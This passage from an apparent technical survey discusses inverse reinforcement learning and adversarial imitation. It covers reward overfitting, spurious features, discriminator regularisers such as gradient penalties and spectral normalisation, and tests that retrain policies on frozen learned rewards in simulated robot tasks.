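Pictures of the learned rewards suggest an explanation. BC-IRL's reward looks like a bowl centred on the goal, so it reflects the distance to the goal everywhere. AIRL's reward is high along the four demonstrated paths, which form an X, and low everywhere else.

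The error margins make the averages hard to interpret. Szot and colleagues label them as standard errors over the three runs, but some are larger than the average, which is impossible for the standard error of three non-negative numbers. If the margins are standard deviations, as in their results for the robot tasks, then one AIRL run ended at about 1.43 and the other two averaged about 0.08, the same as in training. Likewise, one run of exact maximum-entropy IRL ended at about 1.08 and the other two ended near zero. On this reading, AIRL's reward usually worked from the new starts and occasionally failed badly, while f-IRL and guided cost learning failed more consistently.

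Exact maximum-entropy IRL also did nearly as badly from the original starting positions (0.30) as from the new ones (0.36), so the change in positions accounts for little of its error.

### A wrong optimum or a flat reward

Szot and colleagues conclude that maximum-entropy rewards overfit to the demonstrations, and the pictures support this. But a policy can fail on a memorised reward either because the reward is highest in the wrong place, or because it is highest in the right place but so flat elsewhere that the policy never finds the peak.

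Much of the problem in the point task was that AIRL's reward was flat away from the demonstrations. The four demonstrations form an X and all end at its centre, where the goal is. AIRL's reward peaked only 0.04 from the goal, compared with 0.02 for BC-IRL. A policy that explored for long enough found the X and then the centre. When Szot and colleagues trained a policy on AIRL's reward for 15 million steps instead of 5 million, it ended 0.08 ± 0.01 from the goal.

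This resembles discriminator saturation, which Xu and Karamouzas call "reward signal vanishing" in *A GAN-Like Approach for Physics-Based Imitation Learning and Interactive Character Control* (2021).

A harder version of the task, with an obstacle in the way, shows how much flatness can matter. There, Szot and colleagues also trained policies on two rewards they wrote by hand. One gave the agent reward only for reaching the goal, and the policy got no closer to it. The other gave reward for every reduction in distance to the goal, and it worked better than BC-IRL's learned reward. Reaching the goal is exactly what the task requires, so memorisation can't explain why the sparse reward failed.

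BC-IRL's advantage shrank in this version. The methods had 100 demonstrations, all starting in one corner, and episodes lasted 50 steps. From new starts, BC-IRL scored 0.79 ± 0.65, exact maximum-entropy IRL 0.83 ± 0.01 and AIRL 1.42 ± 0.18. Szot and colleagues describe these results as consistent with the simpler task, but the difference between BC-IRL and exact maximum-entropy IRL is far smaller than the error margin. Even from the original starts, a new policy trained on BC-IRL's reward did worse than the policy trained alongside that reward, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.08.

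Every method in these comparisons used a reward that depends only on the state, so removing actions did not prevent memorisation. Such a reward can still assign high scores to particular places. In the simple task, the network had about 500 parameters, while the four demonstrations contained 20 steps in total.

### Reaching with simulated robots

The larger test used a simulated Fetch robot, whose seven-jointed arm must bring its hand within 10 centimetres of a goal. Szot and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations with goals in a cube with 20-centimetre sides. They then trained new policies on the frozen rewards with goals drawn from larger cubes.

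With 40-centimetre sides, BC-IRL's reward produced a success rate of 1.00 and AIRL's produced 0.94. The original cube fills only an eighth of the larger one, so AIRL's reward clearly had some use beyond the demonstrations. With 55-centimetre sides, where the original cube fills about 5% of the volume, the rates were 0.76 ± 0.16 for BC-IRL and 0.34 ± 0.01 for AIRL. An appendix lists AIRL's rate in the same setting as 0.38, still half of BC-IRL's.

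In this hardest setting, training with AIRL's reward worked no better than reusing an existing policy without further training. The old AIRL policy succeeded 38% of the time, a GAIL policy 37% and a behavioural cloning policy 35%. BC-IRL's result shows that PPO could have learned to reach many more of these goals with a better reward.

For goals just outside the original cube, AIRL's old policy succeeded 74% of the time. After further training on AIRL's reward, it succeeded only 5% of the time, although a newly initialised policy trained on the same reward almost always succeeded. This doesn't fit a simple account of memorisation, and Szot and colleagues do not explain it, but it suggests that the policy's starting weights can matter as much as the reward.

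In a second robot task, TriFinger has to move its three fingertips to target positions, and each method learned from one demonstration. With the widest spread of new starts, the squared distance to the targets was 0.006 for BC-IRL and 0.012 for AIRL. But BC-IRL also had the smaller distance in training, 0.002 compared with 0.007. Widening the spread of starts fivefold made no real difference to either method, so this test provides little evidence about memorisation.

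BC-IRL also needs careful tuning. On the Fetch task in its original setting, its success rate was at least 0.66 with policy learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.001, but between 0.02 and 0.64 with rates of 0.01 or more.

### More demonstrations or more varied ones

Collecting more demonstrations does not always cure memorisation. Szot and colleagues repeated the Fetch experiment with 5, 25, 50 and 100 demonstrations. With goals in the 40-centimetre cube, AIRL's success rate rose from 0.84 with 5 demonstrations to 0.93 with 100. In the 55-centimetre cube, the four success rates were 0.42, 0.48, 0.40 and 0.38, so twenty times as many demonstrations gave no improvement. All the demonstrations came from the same small cube, so adding more gave no examples of what to do far outside it.

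Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov (2020), in *Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, separated the number of demonstrations from their variety more carefully. They studied games that generate a new level for every episode. If each level has 1 to 10 objects and 1 to 6 enemies, there are 60 possible combinations. If the expert demonstrates only three of them, a discriminator can recognise the expert's data by counting objects and enemies. A learner playing random levels would match a demonstrated combination only 3 times in 60, so counting would correctly identify the learner 95% of the time, regardless of its behaviour.

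They address this by training the learner on exactly the levels the expert demonstrated. The discriminator then can't use the level to tell the learner from the expert, so it has to use their behaviour. Afterwards, they train a new agent on the learned reward in freshly generated levels.

In MiniGrid, where the agent walks through rooms to a goal, 40 demonstrations on 40 fixed levels gave a reward that trained a near-expert agent on new levels. When the learner instead trained on random levels, AIRL failed with 40 or 100 demonstrations and needed 1,000 to do as well. With 40, its discriminator's loss quickly fell to zero, as it would if the network had memorised the levels. Both versions used the same state-only reward and the same changes to stabilise training, so the comparison isolates the effect of the training levels.

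The number of levels still mattered. With 30 fixed levels, the agent learned to play those levels well, but the reward did not transfer to new ones. The learner therefore needs the same levels as the expert, and enough of them. In three tasks from another game, DeepCrawl, 10 or 20 fixed levels were enough. Ordinary AIRL did poorly in all three with 100 demonstrations, and in one even 1,000 weren't enough. Sestini and colleagues had no way to predict before training how many levels would be needed.

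A maze experiment in *TW-CRL* (2025), which introduces a time-weighted contrastive reward, shows a similar effect when the goals lack variety. In all the demonstrations, the goal was in the same cell. GAIL's average return was 159 when the goal stayed there, but it fell to 60 with three possible goal cells and 55 when the goal could be anywhere. TW-CRL's return fell only from 253 to 221. GAIL's results varied by 20 to 25 points in either direction, so the difference between 60 and 55 means little, but the fall from 159 is much too large to be noise.

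When demonstrations of a task are scarce, related tasks can supply some of the missing variety. In *Generalize and Guide*, Liu and Zhang (2026) give their learner a few demonstrations of a target task and many of related tasks. Their discriminator receives a demonstration and a state-action pair, and learns to classify whether the pair is expert behaviour for the demonstrated task. The negative examples include pairs from other tasks as well as from the learner, so the network is trained to tell tasks apart across many layouts.

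A separate network deals with flatness. It estimates p(s), roughly the number of steps from a state to the nearest expert state. Training pushes p up on the learner's states while keeping it at zero on expert states and preventing it from falling by more than one step's worth per move. The full reward is

d(s, a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)],

where d is the discriminator's score and λ is a weight. Without discounting, the second term is potential-based shaping with potential −λp. It therefore can't change which policy is optimal for a given discriminator, but it does reward a lost agent for getting closer to the expert's states.

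The new reward achieved an average success rate of 81.2% across nine navigation and manipulation tasks, compared with 35.9% for GAIL and 26.1% for AIRL trained on demonstrations from several tasks. The best method without a learned reward reached 40.7%, so most of the older IRL methods did worse than copying the demonstrations. Each part of the new reward helped on its own, and using both helped most. Adding the shaping term to GAIL improved results on three of five tasks.

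More demonstrations of the target task helped up to a point. Performance on door locking improved from 5 demonstrations to 25, while 5 were enough for 80% success on button pressing. With 200 demonstrations, three older methods, including GAIL, averaged 70% across five tasks, and the new method averaged 85%. Adding related tasks improved block stacking only from two related tasks to four, and made almost no difference to lever pulling.

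All these success rates come from policies trained alongside their rewards, so they don't show whether the final reward would work by itself. A comparison in the same experiments gives some reason to doubt that it would. DVD, a discriminator that Liu and Zhang trained only on demonstrations and then used as a reward, gave only 14.6% success. They attribute this to the policy exploiting the discriminator's errors. The discriminator was trained without examples from the learner, so it hadn't learned to give low scores to the odd states that a policy can find.

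### Features that merely accompany the expert

The number of enemies in a level is a spurious feature, meaning that it helps to identify the expert in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes how the discriminator comes to rely on such features during adversarial training, and how the policy then moves towards states that have them, even if its behaviour there makes no sense.

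*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) shows that experts' habits can have the same effect. Suppose two groups of drivers go to the airport, one always by the bridge and the other always by the tunnel. If their trips are pooled and most come from the bridge group, the learned reward will favour the bridge as well as the airport, which may do no harm until the bridge closes.

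More varied demonstrations do not help automatically here, because each group brings its own habits. Ovinnikov and colleagues therefore keep the groups separate and add a penalty. For a maximum-entropy reward, the penalty for each group is

‖E_group[φ] − E_model[φ]‖²,

where φ is the set of features that the network has learned, E_group is their average in the group's demonstrations, and E_model is their average under the model. If the groups are equally large, the model predicts the bridge half the time. The bridge feature is 1 in one group and 0 in the other, so each group adds 0.25 to the penalty. Both groups always reach the airport, so once the model does too, the airport feature adds nothing. Training therefore pushes the network towards features that all the groups share.

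They tested this on a small grid where three groups of experts took different routes between the same two corners. The groups were very unequal in size, with 40, 10 and 1 trajectories according to the text but 400, 25 and 3 according to a figure caption. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL produced a reward that followed the recorded routes and only partly led to the goal, and a standard penalty on large weights did not fix this. With the new penalty, the reward took all three routes into account. In a second grid, five groups all moved to the right. A penalty on sharp changes in the reward made the reward simpler but missed the general preference for moving right, which the new penalty recovered.

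Their robot experiments gave less clear results. They learned rewards from 10 demonstrations each for five simulated walking and running tasks, froze the rewards, and trained new policies on them after randomly changing the robots' body masses. In Walker2d, the new policy scored −3 with an unpenalised AIRL reward, 3,388 with the smoothness penalty and 4,163 with the causal penalty. The smoothness penalty, which does not distinguish between groups of experts, was therefore enough to produce most of the improvement. The two penalties gave nearly equal scores in Hopper (3,383 and 3,335) and HalfCheetah (4,389 and 4,478). They had opposite effects only in Humanoid, where the smoothness penalty lowered the score from 4,452 to 1,789 and the causal penalty raised it to 5,108.

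With GAIL and a third algorithm, the causal penalty had the highest average score on all five tasks, although many error margins overlap. Ovinnikov and colleagues tuned each penalty's strength separately for each task, trying four non-zero values for the causal penalty but only two for the smoothness penalty, which gave the causal penalty more chances to do well. They also made the robot demonstrations diverse by adding random noise to a trained policy's actions. Such noise is a poor substitute for experts with different habits, so these experiments barely test the explanation based on spurious features.

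Comparing groups can't reveal a spurious feature that is present in every demonstration. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) studies a version of this problem in rewards learned from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. Suppose people want a robot to pick the larger box, and in training the larger box is always red. Given a large blue box and a small red one, the reward may favour the red one. More choices of the same kind would not help, because the larger box would still always be red. The method therefore also collects people's reasons for each choice, such as the box's size, which made the learned rewards much less likely to rely on the wrong feature.

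## Ablation studies of penalties, learning rates and early stopping

A reward with narrow peaks at the demonstrated states overfits the data and gives the policy little guidance elsewhere. Researchers usually respond by limiting how sharply the discriminator separates the expert from the learner. Ablation studies switch these limits on and off to find out which ones matter.

### Limiting how steep the reward can be

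A function has a Lipschitz constant of K if its output never changes by more than K times the distance between two inputs. Suppose again that the expert is at 0 on a line and the policy is at 3, and let f be the discriminator's raw output before it becomes a probability. If f has a Lipschitz constant of 1, its values at 0 and 3 can differ by at most 3. The classification loss is lowest when they differ by exactly 3, which forces f to fall in a straight line from the expert to the policy. Under AIRL's reward, which equals f, a policy that moves from 3 to 2 then earns 1 more. An unrestricted network could separate the data better with a sharp peak at the expert, but the policy would then get no signal about which way to move. The limit makes the classifier worse, raising its loss from almost zero to 0.40.

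The limit also makes some kinds of memorisation harder. A bell-shaped bump of height 1 has a maximum slope of about 0.6 if its standard deviation is 1, and about 2 if it is 0.3. A Lipschitz constant of 1 therefore allows the wide bump, which also rewards nearby states, and rules out the narrow one.

The gradient penalty enforces such a limit approximately, by adding a term to the discriminator's loss:

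λ E[(‖∇f(x)‖ − k)²],

where λ is the penalty's strength and k is its target. A target of 0 pulls the reward towards being flat. A target of 1 penalises slopes below 1 as well as slopes above it. Blondé and colleagues also tried a one-sided version that penalises only slopes above 1. It worked about as well, which suggests that the upper limit is what matters.

The penalty acts only at the points x where training evaluates it. Training usually picks random points on the straight lines between expert samples and learner samples. Blondé and colleagues compared this with adding large random noise to the expert's samples or to the learner's. Sampling on the lines gave higher returns and steadier training in every environment except the easiest. They suggest that this method smooths the reward along the route the learner needs to take. The lines also shorten as the learner's samples approach the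 expert's, whereas the noise keeps spreading the penalty over the same wide area.

Spectral normalisation limits a network's slope everywhere by dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input (Miyato et al., 2018, *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*). Common activation functions such as ReLU don't stretch their inputs, so the product of the largest singular values bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. If two layers have largest singular values of 3 and 2, the bound is 6 before normalisation and 1 afterwards.

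Miyato and colleagues point out that the gradient penalty depends heavily on the generator's current samples, which change during training. The penalty also needs an extra forward and backward pass, while spectral normalisation needs only a quick estimate of each singular value. Their experiments concern image generation, where the generator receives the discriminator's gradient directly, so they don't show which method is better for learning a reward.

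Both limits depend on the units of the inputs. If the example measured position in centimetres, the expert and the policy would be 300 units apart, and a Lipschitz constant of 1 would allow an almost perfect classifier. Software often rescales each input to a standard deviation of about 1, which changes how strict the limits are.

### Weakening the discriminator in other ways

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so a weight stays large only if gradients from the data offset the shrinkage. Dropout sets a random fraction of the inputs or hidden units to zero at each training step, which stops the network from depending on any one of them. For example, if the number of enemies reveals which level the expert played, a discriminator trained with half its inputs randomly dropped has to use other evidence too.

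Blondé and colleagues show that, for a squared-error loss, adding small noise with variance σ² to the inputs has roughly the same effect as adding σ²‖∇f‖² to the loss, which is a gradient penalty with target 0. For a straight line with slope 3 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the extra loss is 0.09.

Mixup trains the discriminator on blends of expert and policy samples, with labels blended in the same proportion. If the expert is at 0 and the policy is at 3, a sample at 1 is two thirds expert, so its label is 2/3. The best discriminator between the two positions is then D(x) = 1 − x/3, which rises steadily towards the expert.

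Peng and colleagues introduced the information bottleneck for discriminators in 2018. The discriminator turns each input into a random code and classifies the code, while a penalty limits how much information the code carries about the input. A code with very little capacity can record roughly what kind of state the agent is in, but not the exact coordinates that would identify a particular demonstration.

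Other methods change the discriminator's loss rather than the network itself. Label smoothing replaces the expert's label of 1 with a value below 1. An entropy bonus lowers the loss when the discriminator's output is close to 0.5. Positive-unlabelled learning treats the learner's data as a mixture of good and bad behaviour, so training is less likely to make the discriminator rely on tiny differences once the learner behaves well.

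### The two-number game with a penalty

The two-number game, in which a policy at position θ faces the reward ψx, shows how a penalty can stop the policy and the reward from circling. The slope of this reward is ψ everywhere, so a gradient penalty with target 0 adds a multiple of ψ² to the loss. Weight decay on ψ would do exactly the same. If the added term is (λ/2)ψ² and both players update simultaneously with step size h, then

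θ_new = θ + hψ and ψ_new = ψ − hθ − hλψ.

The penalty damps the circling. For λ below 2, the distance from the solution changes on average by a factor of √(1 − hλ + h²) per step, so the pair spirals inwards if λ exceeds h. With λ = 1 and h = 0.1, the distance shrinks by about 4.6% per step and falls from 1 to about 0.008 after 100 steps. Without the penalty, it would grow to 1.64. With the same h, a penalty of 0.05 would only slow the outward spiral. A penalty of 10 prevents the circling, but it keeps the slope so small that the policy is still 0.37 from the expert after 100 steps.

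The penalty doesn't make the learned reward useful. With λ = 1, the policy first reaches the expert's position after about 23 steps, when the slope is −0.34. The reward then still increases to the left, although less steeply than without a penalty. If training continues, the slope goes to zero and the reward becomes the same at every position.

This game would not settle with a target of 1, because the penalty pushes the slope away from zero whenever it is gentler than 1. Yet Blondé and colleagues got good results with a target of 1 and a strength of 10, and poor results with a target of 0 unless the penalty was very weak. This is possibly because policies for simulated robots spend most of training far from the solution, where a nearly flat reward is a bigger problem than one whose slope never vanishes.

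### From a smooth reward to a smooth value function

Blondé and colleagues argue that a steep reward especially harms the critic. A sharp peak in the reward can create a peak in the critic's estimates, and a policy that follows those estimates can then overfit to the peak.

A Lipschitz limit on the reward helps because it also limits the value function, under certain conditions. Suppose the dynamics and the policy are deterministic, and two episodes start in states a small distance d apart. If each step stretches the distance between them by at most a factor c, they are at most cᵏd apart after k steps. If the reward's Lipschitz constant is δ, the rewards at that step differ by at most δcᵏd. Adding the discounted differences gives

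|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ δd(1 + γc + γ²c² + …) = δd / (1 − γc),

provided that γc is less than 1. With δ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the value function's Lipschitz constant is at most 10 if the distance between the episodes stays the same, and about 18 if it grows by 5% a step.

If the difference grows by 20% a step, γc is 1.08 and the bound grows without limit, reaching about 574 after 50 steps. This could happen when a walking robot is close to losing its balance, since a slight difference in posture determines whether it falls. Blondé and colleagues call this effect "compounding variations". The constant in their theorem is too small, because the proof wrongly assumes that the square of a sum is no larger than the sum of the squares, but the argument above leads to the same qualitative conclusion.

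Training was unstable without a gradient penalty on the reward, even though the algorithm also smooths the critic directly. It normally adds noise to the action when it calculates the critic's target, which acts as a gradient penalty on the critic with respect to the action.

The choice of reward formula also matters because their penalty limits the slope of the probability D, not the slope of the reward. The slope of −log(1 − D) is D's slope divided by 1 − D, while the slope of log D is D's slope divided by D. Early in training the learner is easy to recognise, so D might be 0.01 on its data. The first formula then multiplies D's slope by about 1.01 and the second by 100. Blondé and colleagues suggest this is why −log(1 − D) worked so much better for them than AIRL's formula, which contains both terms.

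### Off-policy imitation without a penalty

The main ablation by Blondé and colleagues used off-policy GAIL on simulated robots. They usually used 10 expert demonstrations, keeping one step in every 20, or about 50 steps per demonstration. Each experiment ran for 12 or 48 hours with five random seeds and 16 parallel workers per seed.

Without a gradient penalty, the policy collected barely any reward. Spectral normalisation alone helped slightly. Combining it with label smoothing helped considerably more, but the return was still far below the expert's. With the gradient penalty, the policy came close to the expert's return, and adding the other regularisers made hardly any difference. The gap was substantial on every task except InvertedDoublePendulum, an easy balancing task.

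The penalty mattered much less for on-policy GAIL, which trains on fresh data from the current policy, than for the off-policy version. On-policy GAIL could reach peak performance without the penalty, and in Ant and HalfCheetah it did so sooner than with it. But the penalty sped up learning in Hopper and Walker2d and gave the best result in Humanoid, the most complex of the simulated robots. Blondé and colleagues attribute the difference between the two versions to the critic. The on-policy version averages rewards over whole episodes, which dilutes a single spike in reward, while the off-policy critic learns from its own estimates and can spread the spike to other estimates.

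Arumugam and colleagues found something similar with an on-policy learner and 20 demonstrations. They tested a penalty with target 0 on the expert's data in four simulated robot tasks. The penalty generally didn't help when the demonstrations included actions, but it was crucial to the improvements over earlier methods when they contained only states. In Ant, it hurt performance in both settings.

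### Half a million agents

Comparing regularizers with all other settings fixed can be misleading if each one works best with different settings. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, therefore varied more than 50 design choices together and trained over 500,000 agents. The 10 tasks included controlling walking robots and using a robot hand to open a door or hammer a nail, and two of the tasks used human demonstrations.

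They tested seven regularisers: gradient penalty, spectral normalisation, mixup, dropout, weight decay, positive-unlabelled learning and an entropy bonus. For each one, they randomly sampled the other settings and reported the 95th percentile of the scores. This is roughly the best score someone could expect from trying 13 random configurations, so it favours regularisers that are easy to tune.

Spectral normalisation performed best overall, followed closely by the gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay, which performed about equally well. This result surprised Orsini and colleagues, who had not seen dropout or weight decay used for this purpose before. The best settings were much stronger than those normally used in classification. Dropout worked best when it removed half the inputs and three quarters of the hidden units, and the best weight decay coefficient, 10, was far above the usual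 range.

In a follow-up with well-tuned settings and 30 random seeds, explicit regularization gave little or no improvement on the easier tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant). It helped more on Humanoid and the robot hand, especially with human demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues suggest that a discriminator can overfit more easily to the idiosyncrasies of human demonstrators than to those of a trained policy. Smaller discriminators also worked better on human data.

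The discriminator's learning rate mattered a great deal when nothing regularised the network itself. With no regulariser, or with only an entropy bonus or positive-unlabelled learning, the best rate was 0.000001, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rates for training the policy. With the other regularisers, performance was not very sensitive to the discriminator's rate, and the best value was 0.00003. A low discriminator learning rate can therefore partly substitute for an explicit regulariser.

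### Why the two studies disagree

Blondé and colleagues conclude that the gradient penalty is necessary for off-policy imitation, but Orsini and colleagues got excellent results on four of the same robots with no restraint. The most likely explanation is tuning. Blondé and colleagues changed the restraint while keeping the rest of the configuration fixed, and they limit their claim to their own computational setting. If their discriminator's learning rate suited a penalised network, it was probably too high for an unpenalised one. The two results would then be consistent, because training works over a wide range of learning rates with a penalty but only at low rates without one.

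In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues add that dropout and weight decay also make a network smoother. They cite a result that dropout multiplies each layer's Lipschitz constant by the fraction of units it keeps. That fraction would be a quarter at the best setting Orsini and colleagues found. A very low learning rate may have a similar effect. Adam, the optimiser in that study, usually changes a weight by at most about the learning rate in one update. After 100,000 updates, a weight has moved by at most about 0.1 at the lowest rate and 3 at the higher one, so the network trained at the lowest rate may not have had time to become steep.

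This account doesn't explain why spectral normalisation, the best restraint in Orsini and colleagues' study, helped so little in Blondé and colleagues' study. If only a Lipschitz limit mattered, spectral normalisation should have worked in both. The gradient penalty with target 1 also makes gentle slopes steeper, but the one-sided version doesn't and worked just as well, so this steepening doesn't seem to explain the difference. The remaining candidates are differences in other settings, such as the learning rate or input scaling. Orsini and colleagues found that input scaling interacted strongly with the choice of restraint in some environments, including Ant.

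Results for positive-unlabelled learning also conflict. Blondé and colleagues never obtained an expert-like policy with it, but Orsini and colleagues found it the best regulariser on both tasks with human demonstrations. It was one of the methods that needed the very low learning rate, so a fixed configuration could easily have put it at a disadvantage.

### Scores for policies, not rewards

Both studies evaluated the policy that trained alongside the reward. Orsini and colleagues measured the policy's true return 10 times during training and averaged the results, so a configuration scored well if its policy learned to imitate quickly. Neither study's score depends on whether the final reward could train another policy. In the two-number game, the penalty with λ = 1 would score well by such a measure even though the final reward is flat.

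The best configuration in the large study omitted two parts of AIRL, the shaping term and the policy's own log-probability in the discriminator. Orsini and colleagues acknowledge that both are meant to make the learned reward transferable. The shaping term made little difference to imitation, and the log-probability made it significantly worse, mainly because it worked badly with an off-policy learner. Without these parts, the discriminator is an ordinary GAIL classifier, whose reward becomes uninformative if imitation succeeds perfectly.

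A smooth reward can still be wrong in new conditions. The entangled reward in the corridor example varies by less than 0.2 between moves, so limiting its steepness would not remove the error.

Limiting how fast a learned reward can change can also distort it when the true reward is steep. For example, a driver may strongly object to straying 10 centimetres over a white line. If the learned reward can change by at most 1 per metre, straying that far can lower it by at most 0.1, while moving along a 3-metre stretch of road can raise it by up to 3. The car may then cut across the line to gain a little distance.

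Some evidence suggests that restraints can help a frozen reward transfer to new settings. In Ovinnikov and colleagues' tests with changed body masses, a smoothness penalty on AIRL's reward greatly improved transfer in Walker2d but worsened it in Humanoid. Peng and colleagues report that they could train policies in new settings on rewards learned by AIRL with an information bottleneck. However, an engineer can't use the large comparison of restraints to choose one for transfer.

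### Training the reward more slowly

"Early stopping" can refer to limiting reward training, ending the learner's episodes early, or choosing which saved version of the reward to keep. These have different effects, so evidence for one doesn't support the others.

The best evidence for limiting the reward's training is the low learning rate that Orsini and colleagues found for unrestrained discriminators. This agrees with the convergence proof by Zeng and colleagues, which requires the reward to change more slowly than the policy. However, Orsini and colleagues also found that giving the discriminator twice as many updates as the policy slightly improved results on the robot-hand tasks, so the size of the updates seems to matter more than their number.

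Stopping the reward's training before the policy starts learning is too early. Blondé and colleagues tested random expert distillation, which learns a reward from the expert's data alone and then leaves it fixed. In every environment, the policy reached a mediocre level and stayed there. They explain that once the policy roughly resembled the expert, it received almost the same reward whatever it did, so it only kept the episode going. An adversarial reward would have continued to adapt to the remaining differences between the policy and the expert.

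### Ending episodes early

In 2019, Zolna and colleagues proposed actor early stopping, which uses the discriminator's scores to decide when to end the learner's episode, and so changes the data rather than the network.

The door task shows why the end of an episode can matter. The human demonstrators decided when they had finished, but the learner always had to continue for exactly 200 steps. A learner that opens the door after 100 steps spends the other 100 in situations that the demonstrations may barely cover. The discriminator can use those steps to recognise the learner, even if the learner opened the door perfectly.

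Ending an episode also changes the total reward the learner can receive. If D is 0.1 at every step, the reward −log(1 − D) is about 0.105 per step, so even a poor imitator gains by keeping the episode going. With the reward log D, the same imitator receives about −2.3 per step and does best by ending the episode as soon as possible. A rule for ending episodes can therefore encourage or discourage behaviour for reasons unrelated to the demonstrations.

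A common correction is to add an absorbing state, which the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves. The discriminator also learns a reward for this state, so the total reward after an episode ends is no longer fixed at zero. Orsini and colleagues tested this on the five tasks where better behaviour leads to longer episodes. The reward −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas only without the absorbing state. They conclude that the bias towards long episodes had produced much of the apparent imitation. Blondé and colleagues found that the absorbing state generally improved performance, but their policies learned more than survival even without it.

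These rules also matter to anyone who reuses the reward. If a stopping rule removes everything after a certain point, the reward network never trains on the states that would have followed. A new policy without the same rule can reach those states, where the reward depends on how the network generalises.

### Choosing a checkpoint without the true reward

In supervised learning, early stopping means tracking the error on held-out data and keeping the version of the network saved before that error starts to rise. The same approach could work for a reward, as in the example of the robot that chose left, left and right in three demonstrations. Suppose all three rewards start at zero and training uses a step size of 0.1. After 6 updates, the reward for going left is 0.94 higher than the reward for staying put, close to the true difference of 0.92 for the expert who stays put 20% of the time.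 After 1,000 updates, the difference is 5.7.

The average loss on the three demonstrations falls from 0.86 to 0.64, while the expected loss on new demonstrations from the same expert rises from 1.03 to 1.76 because the model now gives almost no probability to staying. Held-out demonstrations could therefore help determine when to stop training. However, holding back one of the three recordings removes a third of the training data, and a single extra recording would probably not include staying either.

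A discriminator that scores its training demonstrations much higher than held-out ones has probably memorised them. Its scores for the learner are harder to interpret, because a score near 0.5 can mean either that the learner imitates well or that the discriminator is too weak to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrations. The learner's total reward is also hard to interpret, because the reward function changes between checkpoints.

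Benchmark studies can use the true reward to choose the best settings, as Orsini and colleagues did. Someone who needs IRL cannot do this because no reward is available. Orsini and colleagues refer to separate work by Hussenot and colleagues on selecting settings for imitation learning without the true reward.

Held-out demonstrations from the training environment still can't show whether a reward is entangled with that environment's dynamics, because a reward and its shaped version predict the expert's actions equally well there. Good imitation doesn't identify a good checkpoint either. When the policy in the two-number game first matches the expert, the reward still points left. Freezing the reward at several checkpoints and training a new policy on each is a more direct check, but it requires a full reinforcement learning run every time.

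## Retraining a new policy on the frozen reward

Most of the scores in the last section come from policies trained alongside their rewards. The retraining test instead trains a new policy using only the final reward. The dynamics and starting states stay the same, so the test is mild, but many rewards still fail it, including some whose original policies matched the expert.

### What the last discriminator has forgotten

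A robot learning to walk first needs a reward that distinguishes standing from falling, and later one that distinguishes a good gait from a slightly better one. A discriminator trained alongside the policy can provide the first and then the second without ever providing both at once.

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, argue that the discriminator usually forgets how to score bad behaviour. It has to separate the expert from the current policy, so its task changes at every iteration. Neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data destroys what they learned from old data. By the end of training, the discriminator has seen only good policies for a long time and may no longer give bad behaviour a low score.

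For example, suppose the expert is at position 0 on a line, and the policy starts at position 5 and moves one unit closer after each reward update. Each version of the discriminator gives the expert's position a score of 1 and the policy's current position a score of −1, while the scores of positions the policy has left drift back to 0. The version trained against a policy at position 1 leads that policy to the expert. But it gives a new policy at position 5 no reason to move, and a policy at position 2 would lower its score from 0 to −1 by moving closer, so a new policy that starts at position 5 and improves only in small steps will never reach the expert.

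Luo and colleagues looked for this effect in HalfCheetah. They trained GAIL and saved its discriminator every five iterations. They also trained a policy on the true reward and recorded its behaviour at every stage, from incompetent to expert, then scored all the recordings with each saved discriminator. The early discriminators were better at recognising poor behaviour, while the late ones were better at telling good behaviour from the expert's. The final discriminator gave poor behaviour a higher reward than good behaviour, so it must have lost the earlier ability to recognise poor behaviour as training went on.

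The effect may be weaker with other settings. The discriminator's learning rate was 0.001, 33 to 1,000 times the best rates that Orsini and colleagues found, and a network that changes faster probably forgets faster.

### Storing the reward in a separate network

One remedy is to use the discriminator only for measurement and store the reward in another network. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, do this by choosing a reward whose optimal policy visits each state as often as the expert does. They derive the gradient of the difference L between the two state distributions:

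∇L(θ) = (1/αT) cov(Σ_t h(ρ_expert(s_t) / ρ_θ(s_t)), Σ_t ∇r_θ(s_t)).

Here T is the length of an episode, α is the weight of the entropy bonus, and ρ is the frequency of visits to a state. The covariance is over trajectories of the optimal policy for the current reward r_θ. The function h is always decreasing, and its form depends on which divergence the method uses (for the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence, h(u) = −u). Reducing L therefore raises the reward along trajectories through states that the expert visits more often than the learner. A discriminator supplies the ratio of frequencies, which equals D / (1 − D) if the discriminator is optimal.

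Suppose an episode has one step and ends in state x or state y. The expert ends in x 80% of the time and the learner 50% of the time, so the expert-to-learner ratios are 1.6 for x and 0.4 for y. With h(u) = −u and α = 1, the update raises the reward for x by 0.3 times the step size and lowers the reward for y by the same amount. Updates continue until the learner also ends in x 80% of the time, which happens when the reward for x exceeds the reward for y by log 4, or about 1.39. The discriminator then outputs 0.5 for both states and both ratios are 1, so the covariance is zero and the reward stops changing. The difference of 1.39 remains, so a new policy that trains on this reward to convergence will also end in x 80% of the time.

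Ni and colleagues call such a reward stationary. Their derivation assumes the policy is optimal for the reward at every update, which their implementation only approximates. They also mix expert trajectories into the covariance, because the gradient otherwise gives little guidance while the learner is far from the expert. This biases the gradient until the learner matches the expert.

In the retraining test, new soft actor-critic policies were trained to convergence on rewards learned from one demonstration. The table compares the true returns of the original and new policies, as fractions of the expert's return. The f-IRL figures are averages over three choices of h.

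| Robot | f-IRL, original policy | f-IRL, new policy | Maximum-entropy IRL, original policy | Maximum-entropy IRL, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Walker2d | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
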